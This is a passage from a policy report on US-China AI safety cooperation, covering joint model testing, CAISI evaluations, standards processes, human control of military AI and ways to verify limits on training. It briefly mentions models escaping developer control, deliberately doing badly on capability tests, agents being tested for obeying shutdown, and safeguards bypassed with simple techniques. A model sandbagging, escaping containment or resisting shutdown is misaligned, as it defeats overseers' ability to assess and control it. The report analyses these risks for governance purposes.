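The two sides could start their work on sandboxes from the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, test the monitoring systems themselves, and confirm that containment works before restarting an agent. Chinese laboratories can already read this advice, so a joint note could add what each side has learned from failures. The note should describe the type of flaw after the laboratory has fixed it and omit the layout of any working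 sandbox, which would help an intruder break in or a model escape.

### Testing the same open-weight model

Several organisations have already tested the same Chinese model, GLM-5.3, separately. Anthropic's tests are reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to the same paper, CAISI published its assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model in that field. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

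A Chinese institute could do the same and compare results with CAISI. Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint testing gives a rival privileged access to models and test systems. Testing a published model avoids that danger because each side can run the model on its own computers.

The two sides would exchange their scores on public tests and the exact settings used to get them, since different settings can produce different scores even when both sides report honestly. CAISI says its results on one common software-engineering test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, tools and limits on how much text a model may process. Neither side would share its private test questions or its best techniques for drawing out hidden abilities.

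A first round of joint testing could test both a Chinese model and an American one, such as Amazon's Ergo. Chinese officials would find that easier to accept than another exercise in which Americans grade Chinese products.

### What evaluations of Chinese models have found

CAISI's published tests show Chinese models behind the American frontier but improving quickly. In November 2025, NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. By July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

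DeepSeek V4 shows how much depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put it about two months behind leading American models, compared with CAISI's eight. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the method, which comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

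CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Findings on safeguards are less consistent. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, according to NIST (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

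### How Chinese developers' safety practice compares

Z.ai went further on safety than Chinese developers usually do when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, and it published the model's scores on two cyber tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also added filters for risky requests and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of open weights.

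OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable models for cyber work, which is a longer-lasting control. Z.ai gave up that control when it published the weights.

The safeguards also looked weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so an independent tester should repeat the comparison. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot weakened the ability itself. This should hold up better than trained refusals once people download a model, although further training might restore some of the ability.

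Chinese developers are therefore doing more testing before release than they used to, but they still have much less control afterwards.

### Whether CAISI is a neutral tester

Chinese officials have good reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality, because its mandate openly favours the United States. NIST assigns the centre to evaluate "adversary" systems for backdoors and malign foreign influence, and to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST noted when CAISI assessed DeepSeek in 2025.

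CAISI's methods are more even-handed than its mandate. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4, it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

The eight-month figure still depends on choices that another tester might make differently. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects but used only one test each for cyber and abstract reasoning, and it estimated the cyber score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 badly on both tests but beat it on all three mathematics tests. A tester who gave mathematics more weight would have found a smaller gap.

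Developers can't train their models on CAISI's private questions, which makes the results more trustworthy, but outsiders can't check those questions either. CAISI could let a Chinese institute rerun the public tests with the same settings and publish any differences. Beijing would have less reason to dismiss the results on the private questions if the public scores matched, and engineers would have a specific disagreement to investigate if they didn't.

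### How an international AI standard is made

If the two sides agree on a method, they can propose it as an international standard. ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, have a joint committee for information technology called JTC 1. Its subcommittee on AI is SC 42, and a standard normally takes about three years to pass through it:

1. **Proposal.** A member country proposes a project. It needs the support of two thirds of the participating countries that vote, and in a large committee at least five of them must promise to send experts.
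2. **Working draft.** Experts from those countries write a first text.
3. **Committee draft.** National members comment, and the experts revise the text until no important objection remains.
4. **Enquiry.** National members vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Final vote.** The same thresholds apply, though members can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
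6. **Publication.** Companies may follow the standard voluntarily, and governments may write it into law.

Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard alone. The American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit that also provides SC 42's secretariat. NIST describes the American approach to standards as led by the private sector. China's member is the Standardization Administration, a government agency.

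A method agreed between TC260 and CAISI would need the support of two other committees before it reached a vote in SC 42. In China, a committee with close ties to the industry ministry handles SC 42, while TC260 mainly follows a different subcommittee, on security. In the United States, an industry committee prepares the national position, though CAISI can contribute through NIST staff.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments and companies use standards to advance their own interests, and the instruction for CAISI to seek dominance will not ease that concern. A common format for test reports would be a sensible first project because it favours neither country's products. It could specify which settings a tester must disclose, which overlaps with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Another candidate is marking AI-generated content, which China already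 requires. Cai Cuihong listed tracing the origin of content among the subjects for reciprocal exchange.

A three-year wait for a vote is too long for numerical limits on what a model may do, because several generations of models would appear in that time. It is acceptable for vocabulary and report formats, which change more slowly.

### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, each country's regulator would accept the other country's tests in place of its own, so a developer could test a model only once. But each regulator would depend on a rival's honesty and competence, and a false result could lead it to approve a dangerous model.

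The two countries' laws also leave little scope at present for recognising each other's test results. Much of the CAC's assessment concerns political content, which CAISI does not test, and US federal law does not require any assessment that a Chinese result could replace.

Joint testing could begin on a limited scale with open-weight models, because the recipient of a report can check it by repeating some of the tests. If a laboratory falsified 10% of 500 results, a random sample of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one false result. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so one mismatch would prove little, but a large difference between the reported and repeated success rates would justify a full retest.

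Closed models are much harder to check, since the recipient cannot run them without the developer's permission. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. Such tools might eventually let a foreign tester test a closed model with secret questions. But American developers would still have to grant access, and Anthropic has refused a Chinese request to use Mythos. For now, regulators should limit any recognition to published models and keep the right to repeat every test.

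## Agreeing on limits and checking that they are kept

Unlike joint testing, which requires each government to share some of what it knows, a limit requires each to give something up, and each will want proof that the other has done so. American and Chinese leaders have endorsed two limits so far, both on military AI, and neither includes a way to prove compliance.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

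In November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published those words in English, the White House in its *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

The sentence in the joint statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could read the radar data, conclude that an attack had begun and recommend a reply. A president with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation, and this would still count as a human decision. American policy was already broader. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) explains that a month before the joint statement, Biden had restated that a human should stay "in the loop" both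 for informing and for executing decisions on nuclear use.

In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a broader, non-binding declaration that called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, and its embassy gave no immediate explanation, Fortune (2024) reported. Beijing may have objected to the wording, to other parts of the declaration or to the forum, so American officials should ask which before they propose extending the joint statement to early warning.

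### Human involvement in major military actions

The second limit is known from Treasury Secretary Bessent's television interview on 20 November 2026. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

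The first version covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of route. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". An invasion clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether the term covers disabling a satellite, sinking an uncrewed boat or shutting down a power station with a cyberattack.

"Involved" is also weaker than "in control". It can describe an officer who approves each target, one who can cancel an attack within 20 seconds, or one who switched the system on the previous day. The third version applies only to the launch, so an AI system could make every later decision once a person had started an operation.

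China has not confirmed this limit in its published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the report did not mention military use. Xinhua's longer account in Chinese has the same general sentence on AI. The Chinese officials Xinhua named as present were Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, none of whom runs the armed forces.

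Such accounts are selective, so the omission does not prove that Xi rejected the idea. But an American official could not hold a Chinese counterpart to Bessent's words. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

The two governments already have channels for settling the wording. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include one sentence on military AI in both languages. Their militaries also have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua. Officers in that group could list examples of major actions and agree on what "SI" covers in Bessent's sentence. China's foreign ministry said in September that the parties could discuss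 the terminology and seek consensus, Xinhua reported.

### Why outsiders cannot check either promise

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos during the Cold War, but no satellite can show whether an officer considered a launch order or merely confirmed a computer's recommendation.

Inspectors would have to examine the software a country uses to command its forces, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. They might learn how to disable it, so neither government would let them in. Even if one did, its engineers could install a different version the day after the inspectors left.

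Evidence collected after an attack would help only a little. Investigators might recover a drone and find that it could choose its own targets, but the records of who approved the mission would be on the attacker's computers. After a nuclear launch, the evidence would come too late to matter.

### Whether arms control is the right model

James Andrew Lewis argues against arms control for AI on the grounds that views of the risks differ and data is lacking. He may have in mind the kind of data that was available for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty, one of the precedents cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Naval officers broadly agreed on what a battleship could do, and no country could hide one for long. AI negotiators have no unit comparable to tonnage.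 The amount of computing that goes into a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, and neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a count of the advanced chips in its territory.

Both countries can adopt the standards and principles that Lewis prefers without waiting for this data. But voluntary standards give little protection against a government that expects to gain by ignoring them.

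Scher and colleagues, who favor a ban on large-scale AI training, see two ways to enforce it: making sure nobody has the necessary hardware, or making sure nobody uses the hardware for such training.

The case for limiting training, rather than use, is that a very capable system may be dangerous as soon as it exists. Thieves could copy it, or it could escape its developer's control during testing, so a government's promise only to use it carefully would not be enough. Supporters can also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without trusting each other, because each could check what the other had built.

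The two governments could limit models' capabilities instead of computing. They could agree, for example, that no developer may train a model able to carry out a major cyberattack unaided. This would address the danger directly, but inspectors would have to test unreleased models, and a model might deliberately do badly on the test. A developer might also discover only after training that its model had the ability.

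Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty should worry supporters of limits on AI. Japan came to resent its smaller share of battleships, gave notice in 1934 and left two years later. Chinese officials who fear being held permanently in second place in AI could make the same complaint about a cap. An equal cap would probably be easier for them to accept now than in January. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported in China Daily, top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, though, so the real gap may have narrowed less.

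The other problem is withdrawal. The 1972 treaty on missile defences let either party withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. A country leaving an AI agreement would already have its chips installed and could complete a large training run in a few months. Six months' notice would give the other country time to respond with its own run, but only if the first country did not start early in secret.

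Lewis is right about the near future, because the two governments currently could not agree on what to count, nor could they confirm each other's figures. That could change if they began collecting the data. A government that thinks it might want a limit in 2028 has good reason to start testing ways of checking compliance now.

### How a limit on training could be checked

Verification has to establish that a country's declaration is true and that it leaves nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, calls these correctness and completeness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds its framework for AI partly on that model.

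*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic procedure for verifying a limit on training. Inspectors first locate a country's AI chips. They then rule out sites too small for a large training run and check that the remaining sites are not being used for one.

Which sites are too small depends on the limit. The figures in the table are for a 100-day run, assuming that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

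| Limit on one training run | Chips needed to reach it | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Inspectors could concentrate on a modest number of very large sites if the limit were 10²⁶ operations, but at 10²⁴ they would also have to watch universities and ordinary commercial data centres. Each newer chip does more work, so fewer chips could reach the same limit.

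The five main methods are most useful in combination, because each leaves a different gap.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring large sites | Statements that other evidence contradicts | Sites left off the list | Low | Ready once both sides agree on a form |
| Counting chips | Chips missing from the declared stock | Smuggled or unrecorded chips, and what any chip is doing | Moderate | Counts could start now; supply records are incomplete |
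| Inspecting sites | Moved chips and forbidden connections | Undeclared sites | High | Visits could start now; reliable monitoring equipment needs more work |
| Checking training records | Declared runs that exceed the limit | Runs missing from the records | Very high | Research stage |
| Monitoring energy use | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and the purpose of the computing | Low by satellite, moderate by meter | Usable now for large sites |

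#### Declarations

Each government would list every site above an agreed size, with its location, owner, power supply, and number and type of chips. It would update the list when a company opened a site or moved its equipment.

A declaration of large data centres gives the other side specific statements to test, although a dishonest government could leave a site out. If satellite pictures later show a large data centre that is not on the list, that government has to explain the omission. Companies would disclose some commercial information, but many already announce their largest sites to investors.

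#### Chip counts

Inspectors would begin with sales records from the companies that design and make AI chips. They would subtract chips that owners had exported or destroyed and compare the result with the declared total. At each site, they would check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips left.

A small error in the records could hide a large training run. Suppose manufacturers delivered 1 million chips to a country, which declared 940,000 and could prove that 20,000 had broken. The missing 40,000 would be 4% of the total, but based on the figures above, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 72 days.

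*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors could start counting AI chips immediately if governments let them into data centres. A reliable total also requires control over the supply chain, because sales records omit smuggled chips and the United States would depend on Chinese records for chips made in China.

According to the same work, export controls make verification easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must take part. This argument is awkward to raise with Beijing because it would give Washington a safety reason to keep its chip controls.

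#### Inspections

A visit can confirm that chips are where their owner says they are, but an inspector cannot tell what a chip is doing by looking at it. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous checks at declared sites. If inspectors could not verify that the chips were being used as agreed, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. They compare this to the rule that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

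They also suggest technical restrictions that would make a forbidden training run harder to carry out. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a chatbot can answer each user with a small group of chips. Slower connections between groups would therefore obstruct large training runs but still allow chatbots to operate. Limits on the numerical precision of calculations could help separate AI from other uses, such as weather forecasting.

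The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks many times. Much of that work resembles ordinary use, and a developer can spread it over poorly connected sites. Inspectors who relied only on connection speeds could therefore miss an important part of modern training.

Few companies would welcome foreign inspectors in buildings that hold their customers' data and their most valuable models. The monitoring equipment that would make inspections less intrusive is not ready, and under the draft agreement a future international body would develop it.

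#### Training records

Records could show how much computing went into a particular model. A check might proceed as follows:

1. The developer records its code, its data and the number of chips in use, and saves copies of the model at intervals during training.
2. It gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, which would expose any later change without revealing the model.
3. The inspector chooses a short stretch of training at random.
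4. The developer repeats that stretch on a secure computer while the inspector watches.
5. The inspector compares the result with the next saved copy, allowing for small differences between runs.

If the two copies match for several randomly chosen stretches, the developer has probably described the run accurately. The inspector must also account for the site's remaining computing time. A site with 30,000 chips has 2.7 million chip-days available over 90 days. If the records cover only 2 million, the other 700,000 could have been used for another run.

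This method reveals the most, because the records contain much of what makes a company competitive. Engineers would need a secure computer that both governments trusted, but each government would worry that the other had tampered with it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites research from 2023 on tools for verifying a model's training data, but no two governments use such tools to check each other's developers.

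That work is about restrictions on research itself, which are even harder to verify. A team could use small experiments to discover a more efficient way to train models, and counting chips or checking electricity bills would not reveal the idea.

#### Energy use

Energy monitoring is the best of the five methods for finding large undeclared sites. A 40-megawatt site is hard to disguise as a warehouse because satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines and measure its heat, and analysts can look for new substations.

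Heat and electricity use do not show whether a site is training a model, serving customers or mining cryptocurrency. A government could also split a forbidden training run across many sites. In the earlier example, 100 sites with 290 chips each would use only 0.4 megawatts per site. The distance between sites would slow training, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that cheating under a ban would probably be highly distributed like this.

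Whistleblowers might reveal violations that monitoring equipment cannot detect, since hundreds of engineers and suppliers could know about a large secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes among its six layers of verification, alongside security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to them. The paper also acknowledges that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against a determined cheat. Whistleblowers would be less dependable in China, where an employee who reported a state project to foreigners would face severe punishment.

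### A case that a computing limit would have missed

DeepSeek V3 shows how quickly a computing limit can become outdated. The Chinese company released the model's weights in December 2024. By its own account, it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each token used 37 billion of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying those two figures and then multiplying by six:

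6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3 used a third of that. OpenAI's original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, used about 2 × 10²⁵ by outside estimates, or six times as much as V3. A limit designed to catch models like GPT-4 would therefore have missed V3, which did better on many tests.

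DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a model trained to reason through problems, using about 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for V3. On 512 chips, this step would take 12 days. Because V3's weights were open, anyone who had downloaded them could have started from the same point, and a rule that counted only new computing would have recorded about a twentieth of the computing used to train V3.

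These figures leave out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so the whole project cost more than the final runs. If the American accusation of distillation is correct, the company also benefited from computing that its American rivals had paid for. Inspectors at DeepSeek's data centre would have found no record of that computing either.

Negotiators could count the computing used to train the original model as well as any later training, but a developer could conceal which model it had started from. Negotiators could also lower the limit every year. If better methods cut the necessary computing by two-thirds each year, inspectors who began by looking for sites with 29,000 chips would need to find sites with about 1,100 after three years. Even then, lowering the limit would not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

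### What the governments could promise now

Without verification, a promise is dependable only if a government would lose by secretly breaking it. The promise to keep nuclear launches under human control nearly meets this condition. A leader who handed that control to AI would give up personal power over the most important decision a government can make, and a software error could destroy the leader's own country. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said the US-China agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand over control.

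The one serious temptation to break the promise is that a government fearing a surprise attack on its leaders might want a machine that could retaliate after their deaths. But such a machine deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so building one in secret would create much of the danger while providing little deterrence.

The two governments could extend the promise to warnings by agreeing that no leader will order a nuclear launch based on an AI system's evidence alone. Both would benefit from requiring a second source, such as a separate radar or satellite whose data people had checked, because a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted. They could also promise to keep experimental AI agents away from their own nuclear command and warning networks.

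Bessent's limit would be dependable if it were narrowed to a promise by each side that a named commander will approve any attack on the other's territory or forces before it begins. Presidents and generals want that authority anyway, since an unauthorised attack could commit them to a war. A ban on all autonomous military decisions would be much less reliable. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone may fight better when it can choose a target without an operator's approval. Some ship defences already fire automatically because people react too slowly to incoming missiles.

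For civilian AI, both governments could promise to require developers to protect unreleased model weights from theft, test whether agents obey a shutdown command, and contain those agents during testing. Each government would have to enforce the promise at home, because companies may neglect these precautions to keep up with competitors. But each would benefit from its own rules even without inspecting the other's laboratories.

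A cap on training does not belong on this list. A government that secretly exceeded one could gain a military or commercial lead while the other held back, and no available combination of methods would reliably detect the breach in time. As a first test of those methods, each government could let the other count the chips at one civilian research centre. Both governments would learn how long a count takes and what inspectors need to see, without exposing a company's newest model.

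## Linking the two-country talks to international negotiations

The United States and China could agree on AI safety measures between themselves and invite other countries to join later, or negotiate with those countries from the start. The first approach has a precedent. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 countries eventually joined. China took no part in the talks, denounced the treaty as a fraud and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

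### Two countries first, or many from the start

The main reason to start with the United States and China is that they have most of the world's AI computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. A limit on training that only these two governments enforced would cover about 90% of that computing power.

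Governments in a large forum also have other priorities. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI in July. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own AI skills and equipment. Most other groups put safety first. An official who raised loss of control with 193 governments would probably spend much of the meeting discussing access to models and computers.

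But other countries have practical reasons to want to take part. Accidents can affect them, as Australia found in June, and they may host the computers involved. The simplest rule for open-weight models is that the country where a model is running must report an incident. Under that rule, Malaysia, which is not part of the US-China channel, would have to report an incident involving a Chinese company's agent running in a rented Malaysian data centre.

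Other governments also fear that the two powers will settle the rules without them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Washington gave its partners a reason to worry in June, when it cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. Participants in a Brookings meeting said that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models.

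Another advantage of wider forums is that they kept meeting when the two-country dialogue did not. Three international AI summits took place between the Geneva session of May 2024 and the New York session of September 2026, and both countries sent delegations to all three.

On balance, Washington and Beijing should start with talks between themselves but write documents that other governments can use. They could publish the blank form for incident notices, let others adopt it, and report on their progress to the next UN dialogue. They would also have to offer something to countries that join. China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer until its richer members created a fund to help poorer ones replace the banned chemicals. An AI agreement might offer help with testing models and defending hospital networks.

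### The summits since Bletchley

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no requirements on developers. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

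| Summit | Main text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement that promised work on thresholds for severe risk | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits, with voluntary initiatives | Signed | Signed |

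The Chinese and US governments have signed the same text when it committed them to little. The Seoul statement came closest to setting a limit, and China did not sign it. The Paris statement contained few safety commitments, but the new Trump administration disliked its approach to regulation and did not sign.

The summits have still had some influence in China. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was among the first 16 companies to sign voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' text. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review that sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic harm. Participants in the Brookings meeting, whose remarks are anonymous, said these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, the report has influenced binding rules in China despite having no legal force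 itself.

### The network of safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China had no national institute to send, since CnAISDA, its association of research institutes, did not appear until three months later. The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. There has been no announcement that China has joined.

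China has begun to propose alternatives. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. If both efforts grow separately, a developer could face two sets of tests that outsiders cannot easily compare.

China seems unlikely to become a full member while CAISI, the American member, has a mandate to look for backdoors in "adversary" models. As a smaller step, Britain or Singapore could invite a Chinese institute to one joint test of an open-weight model, which every member could run on its own computers.

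### The UN panel and dialogue

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva and warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would make its evidence political. Leaving them out should help American and Chinese officials use the findings, since neither side would have to accept a proposal along with the facts.

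The United States has limited its involvement. In February it voted against the list of panel members, which China supported and the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

The UN dialogue may not last long enough to negotiate anything. The panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific subject, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. They thought the UN would be most useful in coordinating existing institutions.

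### What China has offered, and whom it would bind

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park AI summit. It is a political statement and does not require Chinese companies to test their models. It calls for AI to stay under human control, opposes exclusive groups of countries, and supports a UN role in governing the technology.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) goes further because it rests on a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran,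 Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to at least 37. Signing a treaty does not usually bring it into force, and there appears to have been no announcement that this one has taken effect.

India's World reports that WAICO has a council and a secretariat, and that its mandate covers capacity-building, technical standards, compatibility between systems, open-source AI and coordination with the UN. That list does not include inspecting laboratories or stopping releases. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, had proposed a much stronger WAICO that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

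Speakers at the Brookings meeting called the launch more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models. The organisation's known powers support their view, though American participants in such discussions may be inclined to play down a Chinese organisation.

WAICO's members still have interests at stake. Three of its founding members, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are among the five countries whose purchases of advanced AI chips now need an American licence. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, notes that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories, but at least one country, Kazakhstan, has joined both.

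For now, an international promise would affect Chinese developers only if a Chinese regulator turned it into a domestic rule. The CAC could do this for services offered to the public, and it was due to host an AI forum for APEC members in July. If a Chinese delegate offers a WAICO standard, the most useful question is therefore which Chinese rule will contain it, and by what date. Beijing could make its offer much more convincing by requiring companies to meet the standard before they register a model.

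### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a convention on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a text. On 21 November 2026 they agreed only to hold further talks aimed at developing new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules quickly, but opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and others weakened the outcome. The agreement left open whether the rules would be binding, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the result as having no firm commitment.

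China has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons in principle, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 position paper, it described such a weapon as one that is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that chooses its own targets would fall outside this definition if its operator could recall it. Such a ban would barely restrict armies, since few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop.

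The US and Chinese militaries could use the two-country talks to agree on examples of the "major" military actions that Bessent says need human involvement. They could then bring the list to Geneva, where negotiators will need workable definitions.

### The positions in Shenzhen

In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi urged coordination on safety, EconoTimes reported. But it also reported that Trump said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management and that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

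| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Should there be international AI rules? | Opposes global regulation | Xi called in July for shared rules and technical standards |
| Should there be new international bodies? | Has urged G20 members not to create any | Has founded one in Shanghai |
| Should the two countries coordinate on safety? | Yes, through the AI dialogue | Yes, through the AI dialogue |
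| Could foreigners inspect its laboratories? | No offer to allow it | No offer to allow it |

The two governments agree on the last row, which matters most for safety. Trump openly rejects outside rules. Beijing supports international governance, but so far in forms that leave Chinese regulators in charge of Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning opposed political or ideological divisions in governing AI three days before the Shenzhen meeting. That position does not require China to accept foreign inspectors.

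### The Manchester Compact as a test

Britain will lead the G20, the group of large economies that includes both countries, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails:

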